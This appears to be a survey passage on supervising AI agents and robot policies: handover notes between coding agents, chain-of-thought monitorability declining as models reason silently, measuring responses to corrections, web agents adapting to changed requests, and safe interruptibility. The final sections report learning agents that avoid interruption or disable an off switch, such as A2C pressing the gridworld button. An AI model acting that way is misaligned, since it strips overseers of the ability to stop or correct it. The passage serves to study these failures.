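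KC and Budathoki measured effort in events, where an event is a model action or a tool result. A task counted as solved if the final code passed the official tests.

| Successor | Measure | Files only | Full log | Summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Median events | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
| Qwen | Tasks solved | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma | Median events | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
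| Gemma | Tasks solved | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Devstral | Median events | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |
| Devstral | Tasks solved | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

Every form of history cut median effort, by 20% to 59%. History also cut the total text the successor had to process by 42% to 63%, even though the full log made the first prompt about twelve times as long. Successors without a history had less to read at the start but then put more work into inspecting files and repeating tests.

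The headline savings in effort are probably somewhat too high. They come from comparing the median run in one condition with the median run in another. KC and Budathoki also compared each run with the files-only run from the same handover point, which is a fairer test. All nine 95% confidence intervals for these paired savings exclude zero, but each lies entirely below the corresponding headline figure. For Gemma with structured notes, the headline saving is 20% and the interval runs from 1% to 18%.

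The gains in tasks solved were smaller and less consistent. The full log helped all three successors, by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points. Summaries and structured notes clearly helped only Devstral, and the gains for Qwen and Gemma could be due to chance.

In 61 of the 181 cases, the predecessor had already solved the task when the researchers interrupted it, so the successor only had to leave the solution intact. With only the files, Devstral did this in 47 cases and broke working code in the other 14. With a summary, it preserved the solution in 60 cases, which accounts for 13 of the 17 extra tasks it solved with summaries. At least for this model, knowing what the predecessor had done helped more with protecting finished work than with completing unfinished work. A human operator could make the same mistake, for example by loosening a screw because she doesn't know that the policy has already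 checked it.

Successors struggled to finish incomplete tasks whatever history they were given. In the 110 cases where the task was simply incomplete, successors given only the files solved 14 to 24%, and with the best view of the history for each model they solved 24 to 28%. Gemma did slightly worse with either kind of note than with no notes.

History was especially valuable after the predecessor had responded to a failed check. In these cases, Devstral's median effort with only the files rose to 191 events, and its success rate was 19.4%. Adding either the full log or the summary doubled that rate to 38.7%. The files contain the latest edit, but the successor can't tell from them which test failed or why the predecessor responded with that edit. There were only 31 such cases, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

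No view was best on every task. On one task, only the successor with the full log succeeded, apparently because the exact sequence of events mattered. On another, only the successor with the structured note succeeded, because the note identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the predecessor's fix. On a third, the structured note left it unclear whether the code had passed its checks, and the successor with the note failed while those with the log or the summary succeeded. Some successors also trusted the predecessor's interpretation too much and continued with an unproductive approach, despite instructions to verify it.

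In a larger check, KC and Budathoki used all three models as predecessors, for a total of 510 handover points and 6,120 runs. This comes close to comparing policies by the states they leave. When Devstral took over with only the files, its median effort was 175 events after Qwen, 179 after Gemma and 173 after another Devstral agent. With the full log, the medians were 73, 97 and 95, in the same order. The models therefore differed more in how much their logs reduced the effort than in how hard it was to continue from their files alone. The comparison is rough because the models reached different handover points. Devstral's runs included 40 edits after a failed check, while Gemma's included only 14.

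### Would people benefit in the same way?

The full log saved the successors the most effort, but they were all AI agents, and it may be the least suitable record for a person. It typically added about 80,000 characters to the prompt, or roughly 13,000 words. A person would need close to an hour to read that, and might complete the task from scratch in an hour or two. The summaries and structured notes added fewer than 3,000 characters, which would take about two minutes to read. An operator could search the log instead of reading it all, but the result would then depend on how good the search tool was and whether she knew what to look for.

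The number of events is also a poor measure of human effort. Opening a file counts the same as working out why somebody changed it, though the second could take a person a hundred times as long. A person may also have watched the policy work before taking over, which these successors never had. The results therefore apply better to an operator who inherits a task from a colleague's agent than to one who has been supervising the agent.

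Repeating the experiment with people would require a different design. The researchers could give the same model the same frozen files four times because it remembered nothing from the previous attempt. A programmer would remember a bug they had already solved, so different people would have to receive the different views, and their differences in skill would add a lot of noise. Even one session for each view at each of the 181 points would mean 724 sessions, or about 18 working weeks at an hour each. A smaller trial with only summaries and files would be a more practical start.

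Endsley and Kiris tested people who had to act after automation failed. But they varied how much control participants had beforehand, while KC and Budathoki varied what the successor learned afterwards. An experiment could combine the two by giving a handover note to half of the active operators and half of the passive ones. If the note helped passive operators much more, it would be making up for some of the awareness they lost by only watching.

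### When the reasoning is not written down

An operator can also ask a software agent what it did and why. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and she can check the agent's answer against it. But this record is becoming less complete. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning.

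The institute tested this with mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Redwood Research had earlier used different questions to estimate a limit of around 3 minutes, and thought it might reach 25 by 2030 if the trend continued. The two sets of questions are too different for a direct comparison, but both sets of results suggest rapid growth.

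Developers may find this hard to avoid. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and such training is a large part of how developers improve models. Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some properties that support oversight are weakening faster than they expected.

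These researchers are mainly concerned with catching misbehaviour, but the trend also affects honest handovers. Suppose an agent works out that a line in a scheduling program fails in leap years and changes it, without writing down any of its reasoning. The log shows the edit and a passed test. The operator who takes over can see what changed but not why, and she may have to work through the problem herself to find out whether the change is safe. If the agent also considered and rejected two other fixes, she may waste time trying both.

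Parts of a handover note don't depend on the policy's reasoning being visible. In KC and Budathoki's structured notes, software filled in the changed files, the last test command and its result from the records. A model wrote the other fields, including its understanding of the problem and the remaining uncertainty, using evidence such as the log and the test output. If the log contains no reasons for the actions taken, the model has to infer them or leave them out. A policy could still explain itself in a note at handover, and the explanation might well be correct, but the operator would have less to check it against.

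A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning in ordinary use, so tests of silent problem solving don't show how much reasoning is already missing from real logs. KC and Budathoki's method could measure how much harder a successor's work would be without that reasoning. An experimenter would give one group of successors the full log and another group the same log with the predecessor's written reasoning removed but every command and test result kept. The extra effort in the second group would show how much successors rely on the written reasoning.

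## Does the policy respond well to a small correction?

An operator who can see what the policy is doing may not need to take over. If the drill is slightly to the right of the screw, she can nudge the wrist left while the policy keeps its grip, which is quicker than taking full control of the hand. But this fails if the policy treats her nudge as a disturbance and steers the drill back to where it was.

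A policy responds well to a small correction if its behaviour changes in the direction the operator intended, by a proportionate amount and for as long as she intended, without disturbing the rest of the task.

### Measuring the response

An experimenter can run the policy twice from the same saved state, once with the correction and once without, and compare the two runs. Four measurements cover most of what matters:

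- **Gain** is the change achieved divided by the change requested. A gain of 0.2 makes the operator push hard for little effect, a gain of 3 overshoots, and a negative gain means that the robot moved the wrong way.
- **Delay** is the time from the start of the correction until the change becomes noticeable, for example when it reaches 10% of the request.
- **Persistence** is the share of the change that remains at a chosen time after the operator lets go.
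- **Side effects** are changes to anything she did not ask to change, such as the height of the drill or the order of later steps.

Suppose the drill bit is 20 mm to the right of a screw, and the operator pushes a joystick for one second to request a shift of 20 mm to the left. Two invented policies respond as follows:

| Time since the push began | Policy that keeps the shift | Policy that returns |
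|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 2 mm left | 2 mm left |
| 1.0 s (push ends) | 18 mm left | 18 mm left |
| 2.0 s | 18 mm left | 9 mm left |
| 4.0 s | 18 mm left, 1 mm lower | 2 mm left, 6 mm lower |

Both policies have a gain of 18/20 = 0.9 and a delay of 0.3 seconds, so they would score the same on a test that ended with the push. Three seconds later, one policy has a persistence of 100%. The other has a persistence of 2/18, or 11%, and has also let the drill sink by 6 mm.

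High persistence is not always good. An operator who pushes the arm left to get it past a cup wants it to return to its path afterwards, so the experimenter has to decide what the correction is for before scoring it. The experimenter also has to allow for chance, because many learned policies include a random element and would behave differently from run to run even without a push. To do this, the experimenter can fix the random numbers or average over many pairs of runs.

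### How a policy cancels a correction

When human and policy act together, some rule has to combine their inputs. Robotics researchers call this arbitration. A common rule is blending, which Hagenow and colleagues found in 32 of their 195 papers. The executed action is a weighted sum:

executed action = α × policy's action + (1 − α) × operator's action.

The policy has full control when α = 1, and the operator has full control when α = 0. At α = 0.5, the robot moves at the average of the two requested velocities.

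A policy that steers back to its old plan can defeat this rule. Let *x* be how far the arm is to the left of the policy's planned path, in centimetres, and suppose the policy steers back at a speed of *kx*. The operator pushes left at 4 cm per second. With equal weights, the arm moves left at

0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × *kx* = 2 − 0.5*kx* cm per second.

If *k* = 4, the arm stops moving left at *x* = 1, because the policy's command of 4 cm per second to the right cancels hers. The table shows what happens if she pushes for two seconds and α returns to 1 when she lets go.

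| How strongly the policy steers back | Shift after 2 s of pushing | Furthest she could ever push it | Shift 1 s after she lets go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (*k* = 0) | 4.0 cm | No limit | 4.0 cm |
| Moderately (*k* = 1) | 2.5 cm | 4 cm | 0.9 cm |
| Strongly (*k* = 4) | 1.0 cm | 1 cm | 0.0 cm |

An arbitration rule that gives the operator full control while she pushes lets her make a correction, but whether the correction lasts depends on the policy. She could move the arm 8 cm in two seconds regardless of the policy's commands. Once she let go, the strongly returning policy would bring the arm back to within 2 mm of the old path in a second.

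### Three ways of dividing control

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, compared three arbitration rules on existing robot policies, without retraining them. The main policy was π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Under all three rules, the policy had full control whenever the operator gave no input. When she did give input, the rules set α as follows:

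- **Fixed blend:** α = 0.5.
- **Full takeover:** α = 0.
- **Weighting by agreement:** α = 1/(1 + exp(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the movement she requests and the one the policy proposes.

Weighting by agreement gives the policy 99.8% of the control when it and the operator command the same direction, 50% when their directions are at right angles, and 0.2% when they are opposite. The operator can therefore overpower a policy that steers directly against her. But this weighting ignores speed. If the policy is moving the arm towards a table at 20 cm per second and she commands 5 cm per second in the same direction to slow it down, the arm continues at almost exactly 20 cm per second, whereas a fixed blend with equal weights would slow it to 12.5.

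Under all three schemes, a separate rule makes the gripper follow whichever command closes it more, the operator's or the policy's. The operator can therefore start a grasp but can't make the robot let go while the policy is commanding the gripper to stay closed. This is a sensible precaution when the robot is holding a drill, but a nuisance if the policy has picked up the wrong object. It also means that the policy keeps some control of the gripper even during "full takeover".

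Zhou and colleagues tested the rules in simulation on ten tasks they chose because the objects or goals differed from those in the policy's training.

| Who controlled the arm | Success | Average time | Steps with human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 15.0% | 30.7 s | 0% |
| Fixed blend | 92.6% | 11.1 s | 10.8% |
| Full takeover | 93.2% | 13.2 s | 11.7% |
| Weighting by agreement | 97.4% | 13.0 s | 30.0% |
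| Operator throughout | 98.8% | 46.0 s | 100% |

With two of the rules, the operator needed to act in only about a tenth of the steps, so the policy evidently continued well from wherever she left it. This is more informative than the high success rates, because she could do nearly all of these tasks alone. Full takeover did about as well as the fixed blend, so most of the benefit seems to come from short, well-timed help rather than from mixing her input with the policy's within a step.

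The differences between the three rules are harder to interpret. The operator used a keyboard for the fixed blend and full takeover but a gamepad for weighting by agreement, so the device may explain some of the gap in success or in human input. One person did all of these trials. The number of trials is also unclear, because the paper gives 25 per task but reports success rates such as 34% and 98%, which are impossible with 25 trials.

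On a real Franka arm, with 20 trials for each task and method, the researchers left out full takeover:

| Task | Policy alone | Fixed blend | Weighting by agreement | Operator throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a marker off a plate | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Close a drawer | 25% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a cabinet door | 5% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

On the real robot, the operator had to act in 49% to 69% of the steps, far more than in simulation. Sharing control was faster than full manual control only on the marker task. Zhou and colleagues suggest that operators work faster on a real robot because they can judge depth directly.

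The gains are smaller when the policy is already good. In another simulation, π0.5 finished 19 of 30 chains of five subtasks alone and 23 of 30 with weighting by agreement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two other steering methods made the same policy slightly worse, although they had helped a weaker one. The researchers point out that steering a policy that is usually right risks disturbing it more often than correcting a failure.

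None of these experiments measured gain, delay or persistence. A success rate depends on both how the policy responds and how well the operator works around that response, so an operator who has to push three times to get one lasting shift may still finish the task.

### Nudging the robot by hand

In *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025), the policy keeps running while the operator pushes on a handle near the robot's gripper and feels where the policy is moving the arm. The controller makes the arm behave like a spring with a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a steady push of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, moves it about 1 cm from the policy's path. This stiffness fixes the gain in advance at about 1 mm per newton and discourages very large corrections, because each extra centimetre takes another 10 newtons. When the operator lets go,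 the spring pulls the arm towards whatever position the policy is then commanding, so persistence still depends on the policy.

Xu and colleagues wanted to use these nudges as training data. They started with policies that succeeded in 40% of attempts at flipping books upright on a shelf and 20% of attempts at fitting a belt around two pulleys. For each task, they collected 50 episodes with nudges and another 50 in which the person took over completely. The person used the same handle for both, with its stiffness set to zero for takeovers, so the difference in results can't be due to the hardware. They then trained a small second policy on each set of corrections to adjust the original policy's movements and the force it applied.

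| Training data for the second policy | Book flipping | Belt assembly |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy alone) | 40% | 20% |
| Takeovers | 55% | 40% |
| Nudges | 100% | 70% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials. Policies trained on takeovers sometimes made large, noisy movements, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the abrupt switch of control in the recordings. Data from Li and colleagues' copilot mode had a similar advantage. These results show that nudges make good training data, but they don't measure how often a nudge kept the task from failing at the time.

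One of the additional tests suggests that retraining can make a policy harder to correct. When the researchers updated the second policy after every ten new episodes instead of training it once, training became unstable and the person had to make larger and larger corrections. The final version always failed because it inserted the robot's fingers too high above the book. The size of the corrections is easy to record during retraining and could give early warning of this problem.

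### Policies that commit to several actions

Many robot policies plan a batch of movements, called an action chunk, and carry out part of it before looking at the scene again. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) explains that carrying out more of each chunk makes the movement consistent but slow to respond to new information. Carrying out less makes the robot more responsive but more likely to jerk between incompatible plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

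Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked out the resulting delay in *FASTER*. Let *L* be the time the policy needs to compute a chunk and *E* the time the robot spends executing the part of each chunk it uses. If an event happens just before the policy observes the scene, it affects the movement after *L*. If it happens just after, the delay also includes the wait until the next observation. If events are equally likely at any moment, the delay is uniformly distributed between these extremes.

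Suppose the robot carries out 50 actions per second and the policy takes 0.1 seconds to compute a chunk:

| How the robot works | Shortest delay | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out 25 actions, then pauses to compute | 0.1 s | 0.40 s | 0.7 s |
| Carries out 25 actions, computing the next chunk meanwhile | 0.1 s | 0.35 s | 0.6 s |
| Carries out 5 actions, computing the next chunk meanwhile | 0.1 s | 0.15 s | 0.2 s |

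Computing during the movement removes the pauses but barely speeds up the response. Shortening the committed part helps much more. An arm moving at 20 cm per second would travel 7 cm on average before responding with the settings in the middle row, and 3 cm with those in the bottom row. Lu and colleagues instead reduce *L* by having the policy finish computing its next few actions first and refine the later ones while the robot is moving.

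Black and colleagues prevent jerks by tying each new chunk of actions to the old one. They fix the actions that the robot will carry out while the policy is computing, then pull the following actions towards the old plan with a strength that gradually fades. This could work against a correction, because the operator may want the abrupt change of plan that the method is designed to smooth out.

The delay applies only to corrections that must pass through the policy, such as a spoken instruction or an object that the operator moves by hand. Zhou and colleagues add the operator's command after the policy has chosen its action, so the arm can begin to respond at the next control step, a twentieth of a second later in their simulations. For the rest of the chunk, though, the policy's share of the movement still follows a plan made before she intervened. Two delays are therefore worth recording: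 the time until the robot responds and the time until the policy's motion stops opposing her correction.

### Corrections in words

Spoken language can express corrections that are hard to make with a joystick, such as "use the sponge to open the bag wider". In *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), one policy chooses the next short instruction based on the scene, and a second policy carries it out. A person's spoken correction temporarily replaces the first policy's instruction. On tasks such as packing a bag and making trail mix, live corrections raised success from 15% to 50%. After the researchers retrained the first policy on the corrections, success reached 45% without help.

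This worked partly because the people who recorded the second policy's training data for Shi and colleagues described each movement aloud, including small corrections such as "move the left arm towards me". In *No, to the Right* (2023), the person stays in control of the movement, and her words change what her controls do. After she says "tilt down a little bit", the controls are better suited to tilting.

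Policies without such preparation may respond very poorly. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five vision-language-action models on simulated tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. They collected failed runs and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write a correction for each, such as moving the gripper further right before closing it. They then repeated each run from the same starting point in several ways. One repeat changed only the random numbers, one added the correction to the instruction, one added a reversed correction ("further left"), and one added a neutral sentence asking the robot to succeed.

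If a policy responds properly to corrections, the correct one should rescue the most runs and the reversed one the fewest. The table shows the share of failed runs that each repeat rescued. The last column shows how often the arm was further in the requested direction with the correct correction than with the reversed one, which would happen about 50% of the time by chance.

| Policies | New random numbers | Correction | Reversed correction | Neutral sentence | Right direction |
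|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 20.9% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 19.7% | 53.5% |
| Retrained on the usual instructions | 13.1% | 5.9% | 3.8% | 6.3% | 52.7% |
| Retrained on detailed instructions | 14.4% | 12.1% | 9.6% | 11.8% | 84.4% |

For the released policies, good advice was about half as effective as trying again. The neutral sentence did little harm, so the extra length of the instruction doesn't explain the drop. Bad corrections don't seem to be the main cause either, since 44 of the 50 that the researchers checked identified what had gone wrong.

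Park and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause. Robot datasets usually attach one instruction to a whole recording, so a policy can use the words to identify the task and then ignore them. *SwitchVLA* (2025) similarly attributes robots' difficulty with mid-task instructions to the assumption that the task is fixed. To test their idea, Park and colleagues added about 270,000 sentences describing the movement in each part of a recording. Retrained policies moved in the requested direction in 84% of cases, and the typical distance between runs with opposite corrections rose from 0.2 cm to 1.7 cm. This is close to a measurement of gain, but calculating gain requires a requested distance, which "further right" doesn't specify.

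The retrained policies followed corrections much more often, but the corrections rescued no more runs than the neutral sentence did. Moving right when told to helps only if the policy moves far enough and at the right moment. The policies also became more obedient only for some kinds of instruction. In another test, an invisible barrier blocked one side of the carrot, and the instruction specified which side was open. Every successful run by every policy passed over the barrier. The added sentences had mostly described directions of movement and rarely mentioned which side to approach from.

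In most of these tests, the policies received the correction before the run began. Park and colleagues also had a smaller model watch the robot and send instructions during the run. When it sent one at every check, the released policies' success rates fell by an average of 13 to 17 percentage points, depending on the type of policy, while the rates of policies retrained on detailed instructions fell by 2 points. Some of the instructions may have been wrong, but an operator who constantly instructs a policy without this retraining could plausibly do similar harm.

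A policy that responds to meaningful changes in wording should also ignore irrelevant ones. *One Word, Different Action* (2026) separates decision sensitivity, which is whether the robot's decision changes when the requirements change, from decision invariance, which is whether the decision stays the same when only the wording changes. A policy that reacted to every rephrasing would score well on sensitivity but be exhausting to supervise.

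Language corrections can also be slow. The system in *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026) took about 30 seconds from instruction to execution, because one model had to choose an action and another had to check it. That delay is acceptable for deciding which part to fetch next, but it is too long when a drill is slipping.

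### Changing a web agent's task

Software agents take nearly all their corrections as words. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test called InterruptBench from 165 web tasks, including shopping, finding routes on a map and managing code. For each task they wrote a flawed opening request and a later message that repaired it. The message added a missing detail (an addition), corrected a mistake (a revision) or removed an unnecessary condition (a retraction). Together, the request and message always meant the same as the original task, so the original answer still applied.

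The researchers first let the agent work on the flawed request without interruption and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60% of that run, inserted the user's message and let the agent continue. In one example, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland. A failing agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the form and reported the wrong times. A successful one changed the form and recalculated the route.

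Their main measure is the success curve SR(*k*), the share of tasks that the agent completes within *k* actions of the message:

SR(*k*) = (number of tasks completed within *k* actions) / (number of tasks).

Suppose an agent completes four of five tasks, after 3, 6, 9 and 14 actions, and never completes the fifth. Then SR(5) = 20%, SR(10) = 60% and SR(15) = 80%. The curve reflects both delay and success, since it rises earlier if the agent is quicker and ends higher if it completes more tasks.

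For additions, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 50% after 10 actions and 55% after 30. After 30 actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at about 44%, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 38%, DeepSeek-V3.1 at 30%, Qwen3 at 26% and Mistral Large 3 at 23%. All the curves flattened after about 10 actions, so an agent that hadn't adapted by then rarely adapted later.

Some of these successes might have happened without the message. The researchers therefore compared each interrupted run with one that never received the message, judged by the same final answer. This no-update baseline sorts the tasks into four groups: those that the message rescued, those that it spoiled, and those that succeeded or failed either way. The results for Opus were:

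| Message | Succeeded without it | Succeeded with it | Rescued | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 22 (13%) | 91 (55%) | 70 | 1 |
| Revision | 4 (2%) | 89 (54%) | 86 | 1 |
| Retraction | 50 (30%) | 85 (52%) | 41 | 6 |

Success rates with the message are almost the same for revisions and retractions. Nearly every success after a revision depended on using the new information, but more than half of the successes after a retraction would have happened without the message, often because an answer that met the retracted condition was also correct without it.

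The spoiled tasks are the closest measure of side effects. With a retraction, Opus failed 6 of the 50 tasks it could do without one (12%), and Mistral failed 10 of 21 (nearly half). Some of these failures may be ordinary variation between runs. Sending a control message with no new content, like Park and colleagues' neutral sentence, would show how many.

Adapting increased the agents' deliberation more than their number of actions. For additions, the average number of actions changed by less than one for every model, while Haiku wrote about 1,700 more tokens (word fragments) per task and Opus about 140 more. The increase was largest, about 2,600 tokens on average, for Haiku on tasks that it failed with or without the message, so a user would see a lot of activity after her correction and still get the wrong answer.

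The effect of timing is less clear. Opus succeeded in 47% of tasks when the message came 20% of the way through and in 57% when it came 80% of the way through. Zou and colleagues conclude that weaker models do worse with late messages, but their table lists identical figures for Haiku and DeepSeek at three of the four timings, which looks like a copying error. DeepSeek's decline is modest, from 30% to 24%.

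A more important gap is that the researchers do not report how often each agent succeeds when it has the complete, correct request from the start, which would serve as an upper limit. If Opus would complete 60% of the tasks under those conditions, it handles interruptions almost perfectly, but if it would complete 90%, interruptions lower its success rate a great deal.

All six models date from 2025, and today's agents are much better at web tasks, so the success rates are probably out of date. That improvement doesn't establish whether newer agents also lose fewer tasks to a correction. *IHBench* (Smola and Tang, 2026) provides some later evidence from voice agents that follow fixed procedures, such as scheduling a medical appointment. It scores task completion separately from recovery, which includes answering the interjection and not repeating what the caller has already heard. Recovery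 depended strongly on the type of interruption. Closed-weight models completed tasks more often than open-weight ones, and their performance declined about 3.3 times more slowly as conversations grew longer.

### A new path or a new goal

The tests on robots and on software agents both compare a run with the correction to a matching run without it. This can show how quickly the behaviour changes and what else changes with it. But revising a web agent's request changes its goal, whereas nudging a robot may change only the path it takes to the same goal.

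Whether a correction should persist depends on what the operator meant by it. When a user corrects a travel date, the agent should use the new date until the task ends, and going back to the old one is always a failure. When an operator pushes a robot's arm to the left to avoid a cup, the arm should return to its original path after passing the cup. But the same push could also mean "use the other screw", in which case the arm should stay where she put it and the policy should change its plan. The policy can't distinguish these cases from the push alone. It might check whether a cup is in the way, use the length of the push, or ask the operator.

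Gain also means different things for robots and software agents. A robot can move 18 of the 20 mm the operator wanted, and the missing 2 mm may not matter. A software agent that changes the starting point in its notes but not in the form has done half of what the user asked and achieved nothing. For software, it makes more sense to list every place the correction should affect and count how many the agent updated. A final success rate can't distinguish an agent that missed the form from one that updated everything and then misread the map.

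Some instructions are also temporary. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) gives a navigating agent a new task before it has finished its original one, and tests whether it completes the new task and then resumes the old one from wherever it has ended up. This is close to what Herrmann calls an intervention, since the automation resumes after a certain event. An agent could do well on InterruptBench, where the latest request always stays in force, but fail this test by forgetting its original task.

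## Does training teach a policy to avoid being interrupted?

A policy that keeps learning while people supervise it also learns from their interventions. Reinforcement learning makes a policy favour actions that have led to more reward, and an interruption usually leads to less. The policy may therefore learn to avoid interruptions even though nobody intended it to.

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside, which is more important. But it rains half the time, and then the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, trying to fetch a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. This happens even though the designer chose the right rewards, because the learning algorithm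 treats the shutdowns as part of the job.

This robot avoids interruptions by neglecting its work, but a more capable one might disable its off switch. A robot may also learn to seek interruptions if its designer gives it too much reward to make up for lost time.

### Acting as if nobody will interrupt again

Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. Let *I*(*s*) be 1 if the operator has pressed the button in state *s* and 0 if she has not. When she presses it, an interruption policy, such as "stop moving", takes control with probability θ. The robot's actual behaviour is then

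θ*I*(*s*) × interruption policy + (1 − θ*I*(*s*)) × π.

Roughly, they call π safely interruptible if, under any pattern of interruptions, it still learns to act as well as the best policy for the uninterrupted task, even as θ rises towards 1. The warehouse robot would meet this standard if it kept going out for boxes no matter how often the operator had carried it in.

θ has to start below 1 so that the robot can explore. Suppose the operator presses the button whenever the robot reaches a certain doorway. If the button always worked, the robot would never learn what lies beyond. Orseau and Armstrong therefore raise θ slowly while the robot continues to try random actions. One of their schedules allows an exploration rate of 1/√*n* on the *n*th visit to a state, with θ = 1 − 1/√*n*:

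| Visit | Exploration rate | Chance that the button works | Chance of a free random action | Expected free random actions so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100th | 10% | 90% | 1% | 5.2 |
| 10,000th | 1% | 99% | 0.01% | 9.8 |
| 1,000,000th | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.0001% | 14.4 |

The last column grows without limit, so the robot eventually tries everything as often as it needs to. But on the hundredth visit it still ignores one press in ten, which would be unacceptable for a robot working near people. This schedule is meant to work even if the operator presses the button at every opportunity. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that θ could rise faster in practice.

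### Where the interruption enters the calculation

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward expected after taking action *a* in state *s*, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. After receiving reward *r* and reaching the next state *s*′, they move the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards a target:

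*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α)*Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × target.

The algorithms differ only in the target:

- **Q-learning:** *r* + γ × the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) for any action *a*′.
- **Sarsa:** *r* + γ × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action that the agent actually takes next.

If the operator overrides the agent in *s*′, the next action *a*′ is the one she imposed, and Sarsa uses the value of that action in its target. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in *s*′, whether or not the agent was free to take it.

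Orseau and Armstrong show the effect with two states and a discount of 0.5. In the first state, action A pays 1 and leads to the second state, while action B pays 0.9 and stays put. In the second state, A pays 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take B, which pays nothing. Without interruptions, the agent should always choose A, for a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Suppose it has already learned the correct values for the uninterrupted task. In the second state these are 2 for A and 1 for B. The targets for choosing A in the first state are then:

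| Algorithm | No interruption next | Interruption next | Average if half are interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Sarsa | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 1.75 |

B in the first state has a value of 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so Sarsa learns to choose B, which keeps it out of the state where interruptions happen. More training doesn't correct this. Choosing B forever is worth 1.8, while choosing A is worth at most 1.75 when at least half of the visits to the second state end in an interruption. Sarsa therefore learns to avoid the operator even though its reward estimates are accurate.

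Q-learning also learns that B gives no reward in the second state, but its updates assume that the agent can choose A next time. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that standard Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed.

These proofs assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false once a robot has stripped a screw. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for environments where mistakes can be permanent, but it applies to an idealised agent that no real computer could run. They leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without a table of values, are as easy to repair.

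Q-learning is "off-policy" because it can learn about the best policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is "on-policy" because it learns about the policy it follows. This distinction does not reliably predict whether an algorithm is safe. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows that one extension of Sarsa to overridden actions eventually matches Q-learning, while other on-policy methods behave differently. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), another version of Sarsa accounts for an override's effect on later actions but not on the current one, and tries to disable the off switch.

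### The off-switch test

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, turned the problem into a small test. An agent crosses a grid of squares to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. The direct route passes through a tile that has a 50% chance of holding the agent there until the episode ends after 100 steps. A longer route includes a button that disables the tile. The code, DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, contains example runs of 8 steps for the direct route and 12 for the other:

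| Route | Return if free | Return if interrupted | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50 − 8 = 42 | −100 | 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29 |
| By way of the button | 50 − 12 = 38 | Cannot be interrupted | 38 |

Pressing the button takes four extra steps but raises the expected return by 67 points. It would still raise the return if the chance of interruption were only 3%, because the break-even probability is 4/142, or 2.8%. The researchers wanted the agent to take the direct route anyway.

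Two agents each trained for a million steps per run, with 20 runs from different random starting points. The worst quarter of runs were dropped. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy method related to Q-learning, took the direct route, as the theory predicts.

Rainbow's result depended on which action it learned from. When the tile holds the agent, the program replaces its chosen action, "left", with "up", which moves it into a wall. The researchers had to change Rainbow's code so that it learned from "up". If it had learned from "left", it would have learned that moving left gets it stuck, as if the interruption were part of how the warehouse works. A robot's training software likewise needs to record which commands came from the operator.

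The test's safety score can also miss an agent that avoids interruption, because it counts reward only in episodes where the tile would not have stopped the agent. According to the code's documentation, an agent that knew in advance which episodes had an active tile could press the button only in those episodes and still get a perfect score.

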